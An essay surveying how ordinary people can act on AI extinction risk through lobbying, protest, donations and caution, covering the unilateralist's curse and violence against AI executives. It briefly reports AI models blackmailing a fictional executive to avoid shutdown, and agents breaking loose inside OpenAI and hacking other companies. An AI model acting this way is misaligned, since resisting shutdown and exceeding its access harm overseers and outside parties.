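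AI risk is probably closer to the first case, because most people haven't tied their opinion of it to a party. Friends may also be more persuasive than strangers at the door. But most people already agree that AI is moving too fast. Wiblin needs the friend to start caring more about AI than about rent or healthcare, and neither study measured anything like that.

Another project is to post about AI on social media. Wiblin reports seeing bot accounts on X every day that oppose all regulation and cheer on the AI race. Wiblin suspects that whoever pays for them wants journalists and officials to mistake the posts for public opinion, and says the bots "probably" work. Real people have to do the posting for campaigners, because using bots would be deceptive and break the sites' rules. But if officials learn how many accounts are fake, they may start to ignore the real ones too.

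The third is to write to elected representatives, phone them and visit in person. Wiblin says they take personal contact very seriously when it clearly took the constituent some effort. The caller in *I asked my senator to slow AI* asked for measures to make AI less profitable. The caller was nervous and thought the message inelegant, but decided this didn't matter because the senator didn't need to be persuaded about AI: "I just have to convince him that I care." On this view, the senator learns from a call that a voter cares, and a halting call may be more believable than a polished script.

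There is decent evidence that calling legislators can work. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about a particular bill. Contact made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it, a large effect for a few phone calls. But the study covered only one state bill, few rich companies were fighting over the outcome, and state legislators' offices receive far less mail than a US senator's. The effect on a law to halt frontier AI would probably be smaller.

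The habit has spread to people who already work in the field. In *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk*, Kendiukhov (2026) lists emailing representatives among the small, almost automatic things to do alongside research. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wants many non-technical people to switch to lobbying that could produce results within months.

### From one caller to a campaign

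The best-documented lobbying comes from a professional. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes Ishual's first year running the Canadian work of ControlAI, the group that wants a ban on superintelligence. Ishual had been a safety scientist in the research group of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Working alone since July 2025, Ishual gave more than 200 briefings and spent at least half an hour with each of more than 135 members of Canada's parliament, nearly a third of the total. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement.

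That is a lot of access for one person, and it suggests that many politicians had never heard the argument in person. But supporting a statement commits a politician to very little, and Canada has not banned superintelligence. Someone with another full-time job also could not give 200 briefings. Ishual's title encourages readers to find out whether they have the talent, and those who do may well end up changing careers after all.

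In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip President Trump's tax bill of a measure that would have blocked state AI laws. The petition *Stop Congress from deregulating AI* credits Americans who "spoke up". Perhaps they deserve some of the credit, but state officials of both parties also objected to losing their powers, and crediting the public helps a petition gain signatures. The victory was also temporary, as the petition opposes a second attempt to pass the measure, through the military budget.

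Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, make the most ambitious request in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for an international treaty that would ban building superintelligence and have inspectors monitor all large collections of AI chips. They ask ordinary readers to contact their representatives and talk about the danger, and the book's website collects pledges to march in Washington once 100,000 people have promised to come. The threshold helps because few people want to travel to a march that might be small.

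The book became a bestseller, and Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in a congressional chamber in January 2026. On its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) published a post with the same main title (So8res is Soares's username). They gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book for readers to keep or pass on, because "we need all hands on deck". Much of the post reviews the year, including the summer when AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and went on to hack other companies. They cite these events as a reason for urgency, and the events arguably also made the book's subject easier to explain to a neighbour.

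PauseAI's *Take action* suggests activities to suit almost any temperament. Supporters can join or organise a protest, lobby their government, hand out flyers, make videos or memes, sign petitions, donate or buy merchandise. The strongest praise is for emailing politicians, which the page calls "completely overpowered", gaming slang for too powerful. The Michigan experiment gives some support to the idea that contacting politicians works, but it tested contact about a single bill, and PauseAI wants a much larger change.

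The effect of protest is harder to study, because people protest where opinion is already moving. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared American counties near Black-led civil rights protests between 1960 and 1972 with similar counties further away. Nonviolent protest nearby raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent, while violence by protesters pushed white voters away from the Democrats. A few dozen people outside an AI company's office would find it much harder to shift opinion, because the civil rights marchers were protesting an injustice that cameras could show, and the police sometimes attacked them on camera.

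The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, has mostly worked by collecting signatures. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed its open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but nobody paused. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how the public then moved on and began using AI to plan children's birthday parties. In October 2025 the institute tried again with a short statement against developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 100,000 people signed it.

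Katja Grace has proposed a membership group called Firebell, partly to stop attention from fading like that, since its members would keep recruiting others. Grace suggests bell-shaped earrings, leaderboards for recruiters, dinners, and ringing real bells across a city at eight every night. In November 2026 the proposal was still a draft memo, and Grace was asking readers whether they would join.

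### Taking sides and cutting corners

Critics of mass campaigning worry that it will turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Concern about AI currently crosses party lines. If it becomes associated with the left, Republican politicians will gain by opposing it, and further campaigning will make legislation less likely, much as happened with climate change in the US.

There are signs of this already. One day in September, *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10* (Craven, 2026), a daily newsletter for political activists, put the "AI-apocalypse" at the top of its actions, together with election protection and help for Troy Jackson's campaign in Maine. Craven compared Congress's paralysis over AI with its paralysis over the climate, then attacked Trump's promise of $5,000 cheques. Thousands of motivated callers could come from newsletters like this one, but they will already have chosen a political side.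 The petition about state laws was no more neutral, as it warned of "broligarchs like Elon Musk".

Campaigners respond by listing their allies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the backing of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI, but also of the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded, says it has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon have praised their book.

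These alliances show that the issue hasn't split along party lines yet, but they can't prevent such a split, because voters take their cues more from party leaders than from declarations. The alliances also hold together partly because they are vague about what they want. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, accepts that the technology is dangerous but wants companies to answer first for harm they have already done. Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the industry, goes further and calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products sound more powerful. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a talk for Marx's latest book, where the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against extinction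 and campaigners against data centres had so little to do with each other.

So the 40 defeats for data centres don't amount to a movement for a pause. Some campaigners would like to start with jobs and deepfakes, which people can already see, and raise extinction risk later. That may bring in more people, but a town that has blocked its data centre may be content for the company to build it in the next county.

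Critics also worry that campaigns will simplify the subject so much that their claims are false. A newcomer called Mike provides a sympathetic example in *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, an introduction for sceptical readers. Mike describes an experiment in which most AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, and concludes that "AIs do whatever it takes to achieve their goals". The experiment doesn't show that, and by Mike's own account the models resorted to blackmail less often when told not to. To Mike's credit, the post asks for corrections and says that Mike has since learned more about whether language models alone can lead to AGI, but most people who share an article never see the corrections.

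One reply is that careful wording can mislead as well. In November Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would wreck readers' normal lives within a year, perhaps by killing or enslaving them. Wennerberg complains that warnings like this one are buried in dry qualifiers, and says that protesters with posters saying AI will kill us all at least make the point clearly. MIRI presents such clarity as a strength. When the reviewer behind Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* asked why a donor should fund MIRI instead of its better-connected rivals, MIRI answered "moral clarity". The reviewer contrasts this with the uncertainty and confusion of most people in AI safety, including himself.

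Grace's more practical reason for keeping the message short is that a single agreed statement changes less as it spreads and is easier to police. That seems right, and it suggests that amateurs should stick to something like "I'm worried about this, and I want you to slow it down", which is simple and true, and which a voter can say without explaining how neural networks work. Campaigners run into trouble when they add a date, a percentage or a story about blackmail to make the message more exciting.

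### Giving money instead

People with more money than time can donate. Michael Dickens has made the most detailed case for giving to public campaigns. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Dickens chose to investigate advocacy over technical research mainly because advocacy is much more neglected, and preferred it to policy research for the same reason. Dickens had already reached a similar view as a donor in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), citing a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers won't have solved alignment by the time superintelligence arrives. If they haven't, the remaining hope is that a government will make companies wait.

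Neglect is an uncertain guide to where to donate, as it is to choosing a career. Advocacy may have little money because donors overlooked it, or because they looked and weren't impressed. Gates believes it was overlooked, and calls grassroots work arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential. Groups that are short of money become timid and stop attempting the ambitious work that would justify funding them. Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control. Most of the organisations in Gates's roundup wrote their own entries, which nobody has independently checked, so donors should treat it as a list of groups to investigate.

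Small donors also have to consider what large donors are about to do. Coefficient Giving has granted $36 million to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Anthropic had listed by late November, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. If even a fraction of that money reaches campaign groups next year, a $500 donation will matter much more to them now than it will then.

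The money may also fail to arrive. Chen suspects that the field's biggest donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter had asked Claude, which said 10 per cent, but the commenter thought the true figure might be higher. A teacher who gives $50 a month from a salary is a small but steadier source of income, and has no shares in the companies that the campaign is trying to slow down.

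A $100 gift to the super PACs on the safety and populist side would have added about 0.0002 per cent to their midterm spending, but it might pay for a local group's room and flyers for a month. American donors can usually deduct gifts to ordinary charities from their taxable income, but those charities are allowed only limited lobbying. Gifts to groups that can lobby freely are not deductible. Gates thinks both kinds of group are short of funds.

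Someone who writes poor letters and earns a good salary may well do more by paying for a few hours of a capable lobbyist's time than by spending another evening posting. But this can't replace phoning their senator, because the lobbyist, who can explain the danger better than most constituents could, doesn't have a vote in the senator's state.

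## The case for caution before acting

Advice to pick an action and start this week overlooks the risk that a beginner will make the problem worse. A clumsy phone call to a senator probably wastes some time at worst, but other projects can do harm. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* explains how this happens even to careful people. In one example, a first-year medical student finds an injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid, and gets to work. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The student seems to be helping, but the patient would have been better off if the student hadn't stepped in.

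80,000 Hours thinks this danger varies a lot between fields. Global health is relatively safe, because the field is very large and respected and its results are often measurable. Work on extinction risks is less safe, and policy and strategy for advanced AI may be the riskiest work it recommends. It calls this kind of field fragile because people still dispute whether the problem is real, the field has no settled reputation, it is hard to tell whether a project is succeeding, and much of the work is getting rivals to cooperate.

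### Routes to harm

80,000 Hours lists six ways people can cause harm unintentionally. The most obvious is making a mistake that a more experienced person would have avoided, and in AI that mistake may involve dangerous information. Suppose a newcomer discovers an easy way to make a freely downloadable model give advice on biological weapons. Publishing the discovery to alert politicians is a natural reaction, but it may also alert someone who wants to misuse it. A more experienced researcher would first have asked the developer, or a government testing body, who needed to know.

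People can be right about a problem and still make mistakes in how they act on it. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis realised that doctors could save patients' lives by washing their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. According to 80,000 Hours, miscommunication and hospital politics then gave him a reputation as a crank, his colleagues abandoned the practice, and thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right. The example fits slightly awkwardly with 80,000 Hours' advice to listen to colleagues, since Semmelweis's colleagues were wrong.

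The second route is through reputation, because outsiders often judge a field by its worst member. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning money to give it away. When FTX collapsed in 2022 and prosecutors charged him with fraud, the scandal hurt the causes he had supported, including AI safety. Damage can also happen without any publicity, as when someone with a half-formed plan for an AI safety institute asks ten rich donors for money, can't answer the obvious objections, and leaves all ten less willing to meet the next applicant.

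A persuasive founder can also draw donors and staff away from better projects. Managers are so scarce that another research fellowship might hire the one person who could have run a policy programme. Just announcing a project can crowd out others. If someone announces a group to advise Kenya's parliament on AI and then loses interest, a better-qualified Kenyan lawyer may already have dropped the same idea. 80,000 Hours thinks its own plan to research careers delayed others in effective altruism from starting anything similar.

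Early choices can also be hard to undo. 80,000 Hours once promoted earning to give partly because it brought easy publicity, and many people still think it is the organisation's top recommendation. Briefing politicians carries a similar risk, because a member of parliament who first hears about superintelligence from an unconvincing visitor may not agree to a second meeting.

The last route is poor coordination. Every newcomer takes up colleagues' time, and trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. PauseAI has had this trouble with Stop AI, which two people formerly involved in PauseAI founded in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she had expelled them because they wanted illegal protests. Outsiders easily confuse the two names, so each group has to answer for the other's actions.

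The six do not include speeding up AI, because 80,000 Hours sets aside projects that succeed but whose success turns out to be bad. Yet speeding up AI may be the biggest risk in AI safety work. Warnings about AI give it publicity, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell.

Part of this list no longer fits AI safety. First impressions matter most when few people have heard of a subject, but American candidates fought an election partly over AI this year, so few voters will get their first impression of it from a newcomer's blog. Dangerous information, however, becomes more dangerous as models improve.

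How cautious to be also depends on how well things are going. 80,000 Hours points out that a random shock to a field that is doing unexpectedly well will more often hurt than help. The reverse should hold too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent thinks a blunder could add up to 90 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 90 per cent thinks a blunder could add at most 10. This may be one reason the most pessimistic people in the field are often the keenest on drastic political measures. They still need to be careful, because 10 percentage points represent 800 million lives on average.

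### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone is competent, a group will launch too many bad projects when any one member can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The most optimistic member has decided for everyone, even though the group's typical opinion was sensible.

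Suppose that n people could each carry out some harmful act, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, independently of the others. Each person holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 20 people each judge correctly 95 per cent of the time (p = 0.05, n = 20), the chance that the harmful act happens is about 64 per cent. With 50 people it is 92 per cent.

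Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how bad the act is. In their model, each person estimates the act's value with some random error, and p is the chance that one person's error is large enough to make a harmful act look good. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. People are most likely to take a harmful act when the harm is mild, since a small error is enough to make it look good. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. It took only one of them, Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

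The curse arises in a model where everyone wants to do good, so it applies to AI companies even if they all mean well. If several companies could build superintelligence, and each asks in good faith whether it would be safe, the one with the most optimistic estimate will go first.

Among the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this doesn't help when sharing is itself the danger, as with the virus. People can also correct for their own position, as shrewd bidders do at an auction. The winning bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item, so shrewd bidders offer less than it seems to be worth. Someone about to act alone should similarly ask what the act is probably worth, given that everyone else who could do it has decided against it. In one version of the model, two people should each hold back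 unless the act looks better than neutral by about half the standard deviation of their errors. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

The third remedy is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide. Members can follow existing laws, hold a vote or, if they can't hold one, imagine how it would go. They could also leave the decision to the tallest person, who is no more likely than anyone else to be the most optimistic. Biologists let the group decide in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year.

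Too much deference produces the opposite failure, in which a single objector can block a good action. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and any country could block a treaty to halt AI development if the treaty needed every country's signature. The table compares five rules that a group of 20 people could use to decide whether to act, assuming each person has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one and the same chance of mistaking a good act for a harmful one.

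| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good act |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 64% | Almost zero |
| The tallest person decides | 5% | 5% |
| The majority decides | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Four objectors can stop it | Almost zero | 1.6% |
| Any objector can stop it | Almost zero | 64% |

80,000 Hours advises people to show a project to informed colleagues and drop it if a significant minority expects it to do significant harm. Colleagues who merely think the project useless don't count. This is close to a rule that lets four objectors out of 20 block a project, which works well if people are rarely wrong. But if each colleague has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, at least four of the 20 will object to a good project 59 per cent of the time. A majority vote would block it less than 1 per cent of the time.

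These figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely in a field as closely connected as AI safety. If all 20 always agreed, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 64 per cent to 5 per cent, but asking colleagues would then be pointless. It is better to ask a few people outside the community, because they are less likely to share its mistakes.

### Why early organisers preferred conversations

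Early organisers of effective altruism had another reason to go slowly: their ideas might get garbled as they became popular. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. The message would arrive intact if they forwarded it by email. Fidelity is how much of the original survives. It depends on how many ideas a method can carry, how deeply it can explain them, how much feedback there is, and whether the setting helps people change their minds. A long conversation does well by these measures, while a heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four.

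The main example is earning to give. Its supporters explained it in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, with qualifications about who would otherwise take the job and what skills it would build. When they then gave interviews, they got headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." A related model by Owen Cotton-Barratt separates hearing about an idea from feeling favourable towards it. Publicity can bring in some people quickly while putting off others whom the full argument would have won over.

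The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups and runs conferences, therefore became sceptical of mass media. Its *Models of Community Building* recommends spreading ideas in person, locally and through careful research. The AI safety field recruited many of its people through the same groups and picked up some of the same habits.

The headlines show that newspapers simplify, but not that the publicity did more harm than good. Suppose an organiser has 50 long conversations and persuades ten people, while an article reaches a million readers and persuades one in a thousand. The article persuades 1,000 people, so it does more good unless it also puts off many who would otherwise have come round. We can't estimate how many from a few bad headlines. *Revisiting EA's media policy* criticises the community for adopting its cautious habits too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs.

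The model also fits some messages better than others. A reporter could make a proposal for inspecting data centres look foolish by getting its details wrong, whereas a call to "slow down" is much harder to garble.

### Did the warnings create the AI companies?

Guzey's charge that warnings about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it rests largely on Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had helped speed up AGI. Altman made the remark on Twitter in February 2023 and meant it as praise, adding that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for doing so. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reports only that Altman thought Yudkowsky "deserves a Nobel Prize", a loss of detail that slightly supports the fidelity model. The remark was also convenient for Altman, because it made one of OpenAI's harshest critics partly responsible for the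 company.

Evidence from the time is more persuasive. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They announced OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through a lawsuit, and Altman had no obvious reason in 2015 to exaggerate Yudkowsky's influence. Fear of AI was clearly one motive for founding OpenAI, though ambition and excitement surely contributed.

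Very few people took AGI seriously, which also makes it more plausible that a few writers mattered. Altman recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that in 2014 AGI was so far outside the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him about it.

In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, strongly influenced the billionaire Peter Thiel's early AI investments, and helped bring Thiel and DeepMind together. But Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, so some of this influence may have come from his early enthusiasm rather than his later warnings.

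It is much harder to show that these warnings made AI arrive sooner. In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet showed how much neural networks could do, and large technology companies were soon competing to hire the people who built them. Google had the money, the researchers and, from 2017, the basic design that ChatGPT uses. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have released something similar, perhaps a few years later. So there is good evidence that the warnings affected who founded the companies and why, but only weak evidence that they greatly changed the timing. Even a few years could matter a great deal to someone who thinks AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

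The founders seem to have accepted the warning that AI would be immensely powerful, then drawn their own conclusion about who should build it. A campaigner can't easily warn about AI without mentioning its power. The best precaution may be to say at the same time that nobody can yet control such a system, including a founder with good intentions.

### Threats and violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint quoted in the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The charges include attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment,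 as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

About five months earlier, OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had warned the police that a cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. The cofounder had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says that it removed him in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

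Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that violent threats against AI companies increased during 2026. Fear of extinction doesn't explain all of them. One man who allegedly threatened the families of Anthropic employees had applied for a job there and was accusing the company of theft. It is therefore hard to say how much violence the fear of extinction has caused, and the clearest case is an alleged attack by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic. Terrorism researchers are still paying attention, and McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, compares the record so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

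Campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI also had to explain its connection to the suspect, who had joined its public chat server about two years earlier. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, and never held a role or attended an event. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI banned him after the attack and began deleting his messages, but stopped when it realised that investigators might need them.

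San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the campaigners, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He argued that ignoring people's concerns can also push a few of them towards extremes. Boosters of AI may share some of the blame. Experts told Combs that presenting AI as inevitable can make people desperate (*'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, 2026).

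Weiss-Blatt is probably right that frightening messages carry some risk, because the unilateralist's curse is worst with a very large audience. If ten million people come to fear extinction, and each has a one in ten million chance of turning violent, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. Campaigners can't prevent this by voting, because the person who acts won't consult them. But if they kept quiet for this reason, the possible reaction of the most unstable member of the public would be enough to block any serious warning, including a true one.

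Campaigners can still try to make violence less likely. They can say plainly that it is wrong and would wreck their cause, refuse to treat individual executives as monsters, and give frightened people something lawful to do. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The suspect once asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept such talk off the forum, but it also meant the group lost contact with him.

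### What caution costs

Critics of this caution say people in AI safety invoke the unilateralist's curse too readily. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that they tend to raise it when they want to stop someone else from acting. The curse applies only when one person is enough to cause the result, as with publishing a dangerous discovery and perhaps founding the first campaign in a country. It doesn't apply to giving $50, applying for a job, or phoning a representative, since changing a law takes many calls.

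Bostrom and colleagues raise a harder objection themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them, so someone who deferred to the group would have kept quiet. One answer is to count the votes of outsiders too, since the decision affects them.

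AI companies are a similar case. In September 2026, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Days later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging caution too (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). If insiders had believed this for years, then by not saying so publicly they kept voters from asking for laws while the industry was smaller and easier to regulate. Speaking up earlier might also have attracted more investors, but investors had many other ways to learn about AI.

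Waiting is also a decision, and whether it is the right one depends on how likely the opportunity is to last. Suppose a project now has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 5 units of harm, for an expected gain of 4. A year's training would raise the chance of success to 80 per cent and the expected gain to 7. Waiting is better if the opportunity is certain to exist next year. If there is an even chance that it will have gone, waiting is worth only 3.5, so acting now is better. The two options are equally good when the chance of losing the opportunity is about 43 per cent.

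80,000 Hours generally recommends working in an area for one to three years before leading a project or doing other high-stakes work, which fits with Karnofsky's warning against rushing into a job. But it makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some of the people who could help had no time to train first. Wiblin and Lempel (2018) wrote the first version of the organisation's article on accidental harm, and Wiblin now wants readers to take public action this week. The two positions are compatible because most of the actions Wiblin suggests are small and hard to get badly wrong, whereas founding an organisation or publishing something dangerous calls for a year of preparation and a few frank critics.

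80,000 Hours also expects that cautious readers, who need warnings like these least, will be the most likely to heed them. If 15 of the 20 people in the earlier example do so and stop acting alone, there is still a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the other five will do the harmful thing, and the field loses the initiative of the 15 most careful people in the group.

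## The case for forming your own view

People who show a plan to several experienced colleagues often get different answers and have to judge between them. The usual advice in AI safety is to learn enough to do so. *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, an answer in an online FAQ, calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for aspiring researchers, policymakers, grantmakers and anyone else who makes strategic decisions about AI risk. People who have no model of how AI might go wrong can work hard on things that don't help or that do harm.

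Nanda gives four reasons to form an inside view, and thinks some are much better than others. An inside view might help people find the truth, stay motivated, or become better researchers, and it might improve the community's reasoning. Nanda personally cares most about motivation and much less about improving the community's reasoning.

### Finding the truth

Nanda is "pretty unconvinced" by the obvious reason to think for yourself, which is that you might otherwise trust the wrong people. It doesn't seem hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and adopt their views, especially if you average several. Nanda happily defers to Gregory Lewis on biological threats. Lewis has also written a defence of epistemic modesty, the position that you should give your own judgement no more weight than that of anyone equally well placed.

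In a later post, Nanda suggests two crude alternatives to an inside view. You could list the five alignment researchers you most respect and take a majority vote on every question, or pick one of the five at random and adopt all of their beliefs. Nanda predicts that either method would be right more often than the vast majority of inside views. An inside view feels like fact to the person who holds it, but many inside views contradict one another, so many people must feel sure of something false.

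Nanda offers no test of this prediction, and one of his rules counts against it. Before deferring to people, he asks whether they would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians find out when a proof fails, so he is much more reluctant to disagree with algebraic geometers than with moral philosophers. Experts on extinction from AI are like the philosophers in this respect. They can check their forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but not their estimates of how likely superintelligence is to cause extinction. Their reputations on that question depend mostly on how well they argue, and a newcomer can't judge this without following the arguments.

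In March 2026 a newcomer described on LessWrong trying to work out when AGI would arrive without forming their own view. The newcomer saw that the well-known forecasters were all smarter and had spent thousands more hours on the question. Some trait might distinguish the better forecasters, but the newcomer felt sure they had already thought of that too. So the newcomer considered, half joking, assigning each forecaster a face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

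The newcomer now rejects deferring to the experts. "Defer to the experts" could mean trusting the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, or Yudkowsky, or a typical professor of machine learning who has thought about the matter for twenty minutes. Choosing between them requires a judgement about what makes a source reliable. Someone who defers blindly also can't tell what new evidence means until the chosen expert comments on it. And the newcomer had found that reasoning about whom to trust felt rigorous and humble but produced no opinion.

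This is a persuasive case for gaining some understanding of the subject, but Nanda's year of confusion suggests that learning it takes longer than the newcomer expects. A few weeks of study may still be enough to see which forecaster has ignored an important objection, a much easier task than making a better forecast.

### The community's reasoning

Someone who is wrong more often than the best researchers may still be wrong about different things, and so may notice a flaw in an argument that everyone else accepts. A commenter replying to the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that people who have spent longer in effective altruism generally have better opinions, except on the questions the whole movement gets wrong, where their opinions will be worse and nobody inside the movement will notice.

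Independent views also protect against information cascades, in which people copy the views of those before them. Nanda therefore tries to keep his all-things-considered view separate from his inside view. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 post by the philosopher Toby Ord, usually states probabilities that lean towards the inside view, so that readers don't count the same opinion twice. Nanda is stricter, and said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that he refuses to give his timelines or his probability of doom in public, because people anchor on what someone prominent says without asking whether that person knows anything about forecasting. His own expertise is in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The commenter's habit seems more useful to others, since a labelled guess is at least some evidence, but people tend to drop the label when they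 repeat the number.

Nanda thinks the community's reasoning is a legitimate concern but wouldn't give it more than 5 per cent of his effort. *Cold Takes* (Valentine, 2026; unrelated to Karnofsky's blog) gives a reason to worry that people can overdo forming their own views. Valentine complains that taking part in forums like LessWrong has come to mean offering a unique perspective on AI. People with nothing to disagree with stay quiet, while those who want to join in argue for anything they can make plausible. As a result, members express a far wider range of views than the smartest of them believe, and people find it harder to coordinate on what they do believe.

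Suppose 90 of a community's 100 members accept a claim and say nothing, while the other ten each write a post against it. A visitor who reads the ten posts will conclude that the community rejects the claim. To correct this, Valentine suggests publishing boring opinions, and lists several that most readers will supposedly share. One is that many methods for aligning today's AI won't easily transfer to AI that outperforms top experts. Another is that a chatbot's pleasant persona is not much evidence that alignment is easy. Valentine also warns that short timelines don't justify wrecking your health.

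This isn't an argument for deferring. Someone who works through the case for worrying about AI and ends up agreeing with everybody else has still formed an inside view, though they have nothing surprising to say. So a newcomer can't judge how independently people think by counting how often they disagree.

### Motivation and research quality

Nanda finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and an argument he understands holds his interest better than a recommendation does. He treats this as a fact about his own psychology. It doesn't apply to everyone, since plenty of people do good work for a hospital without having checked the evidence for its treatments.

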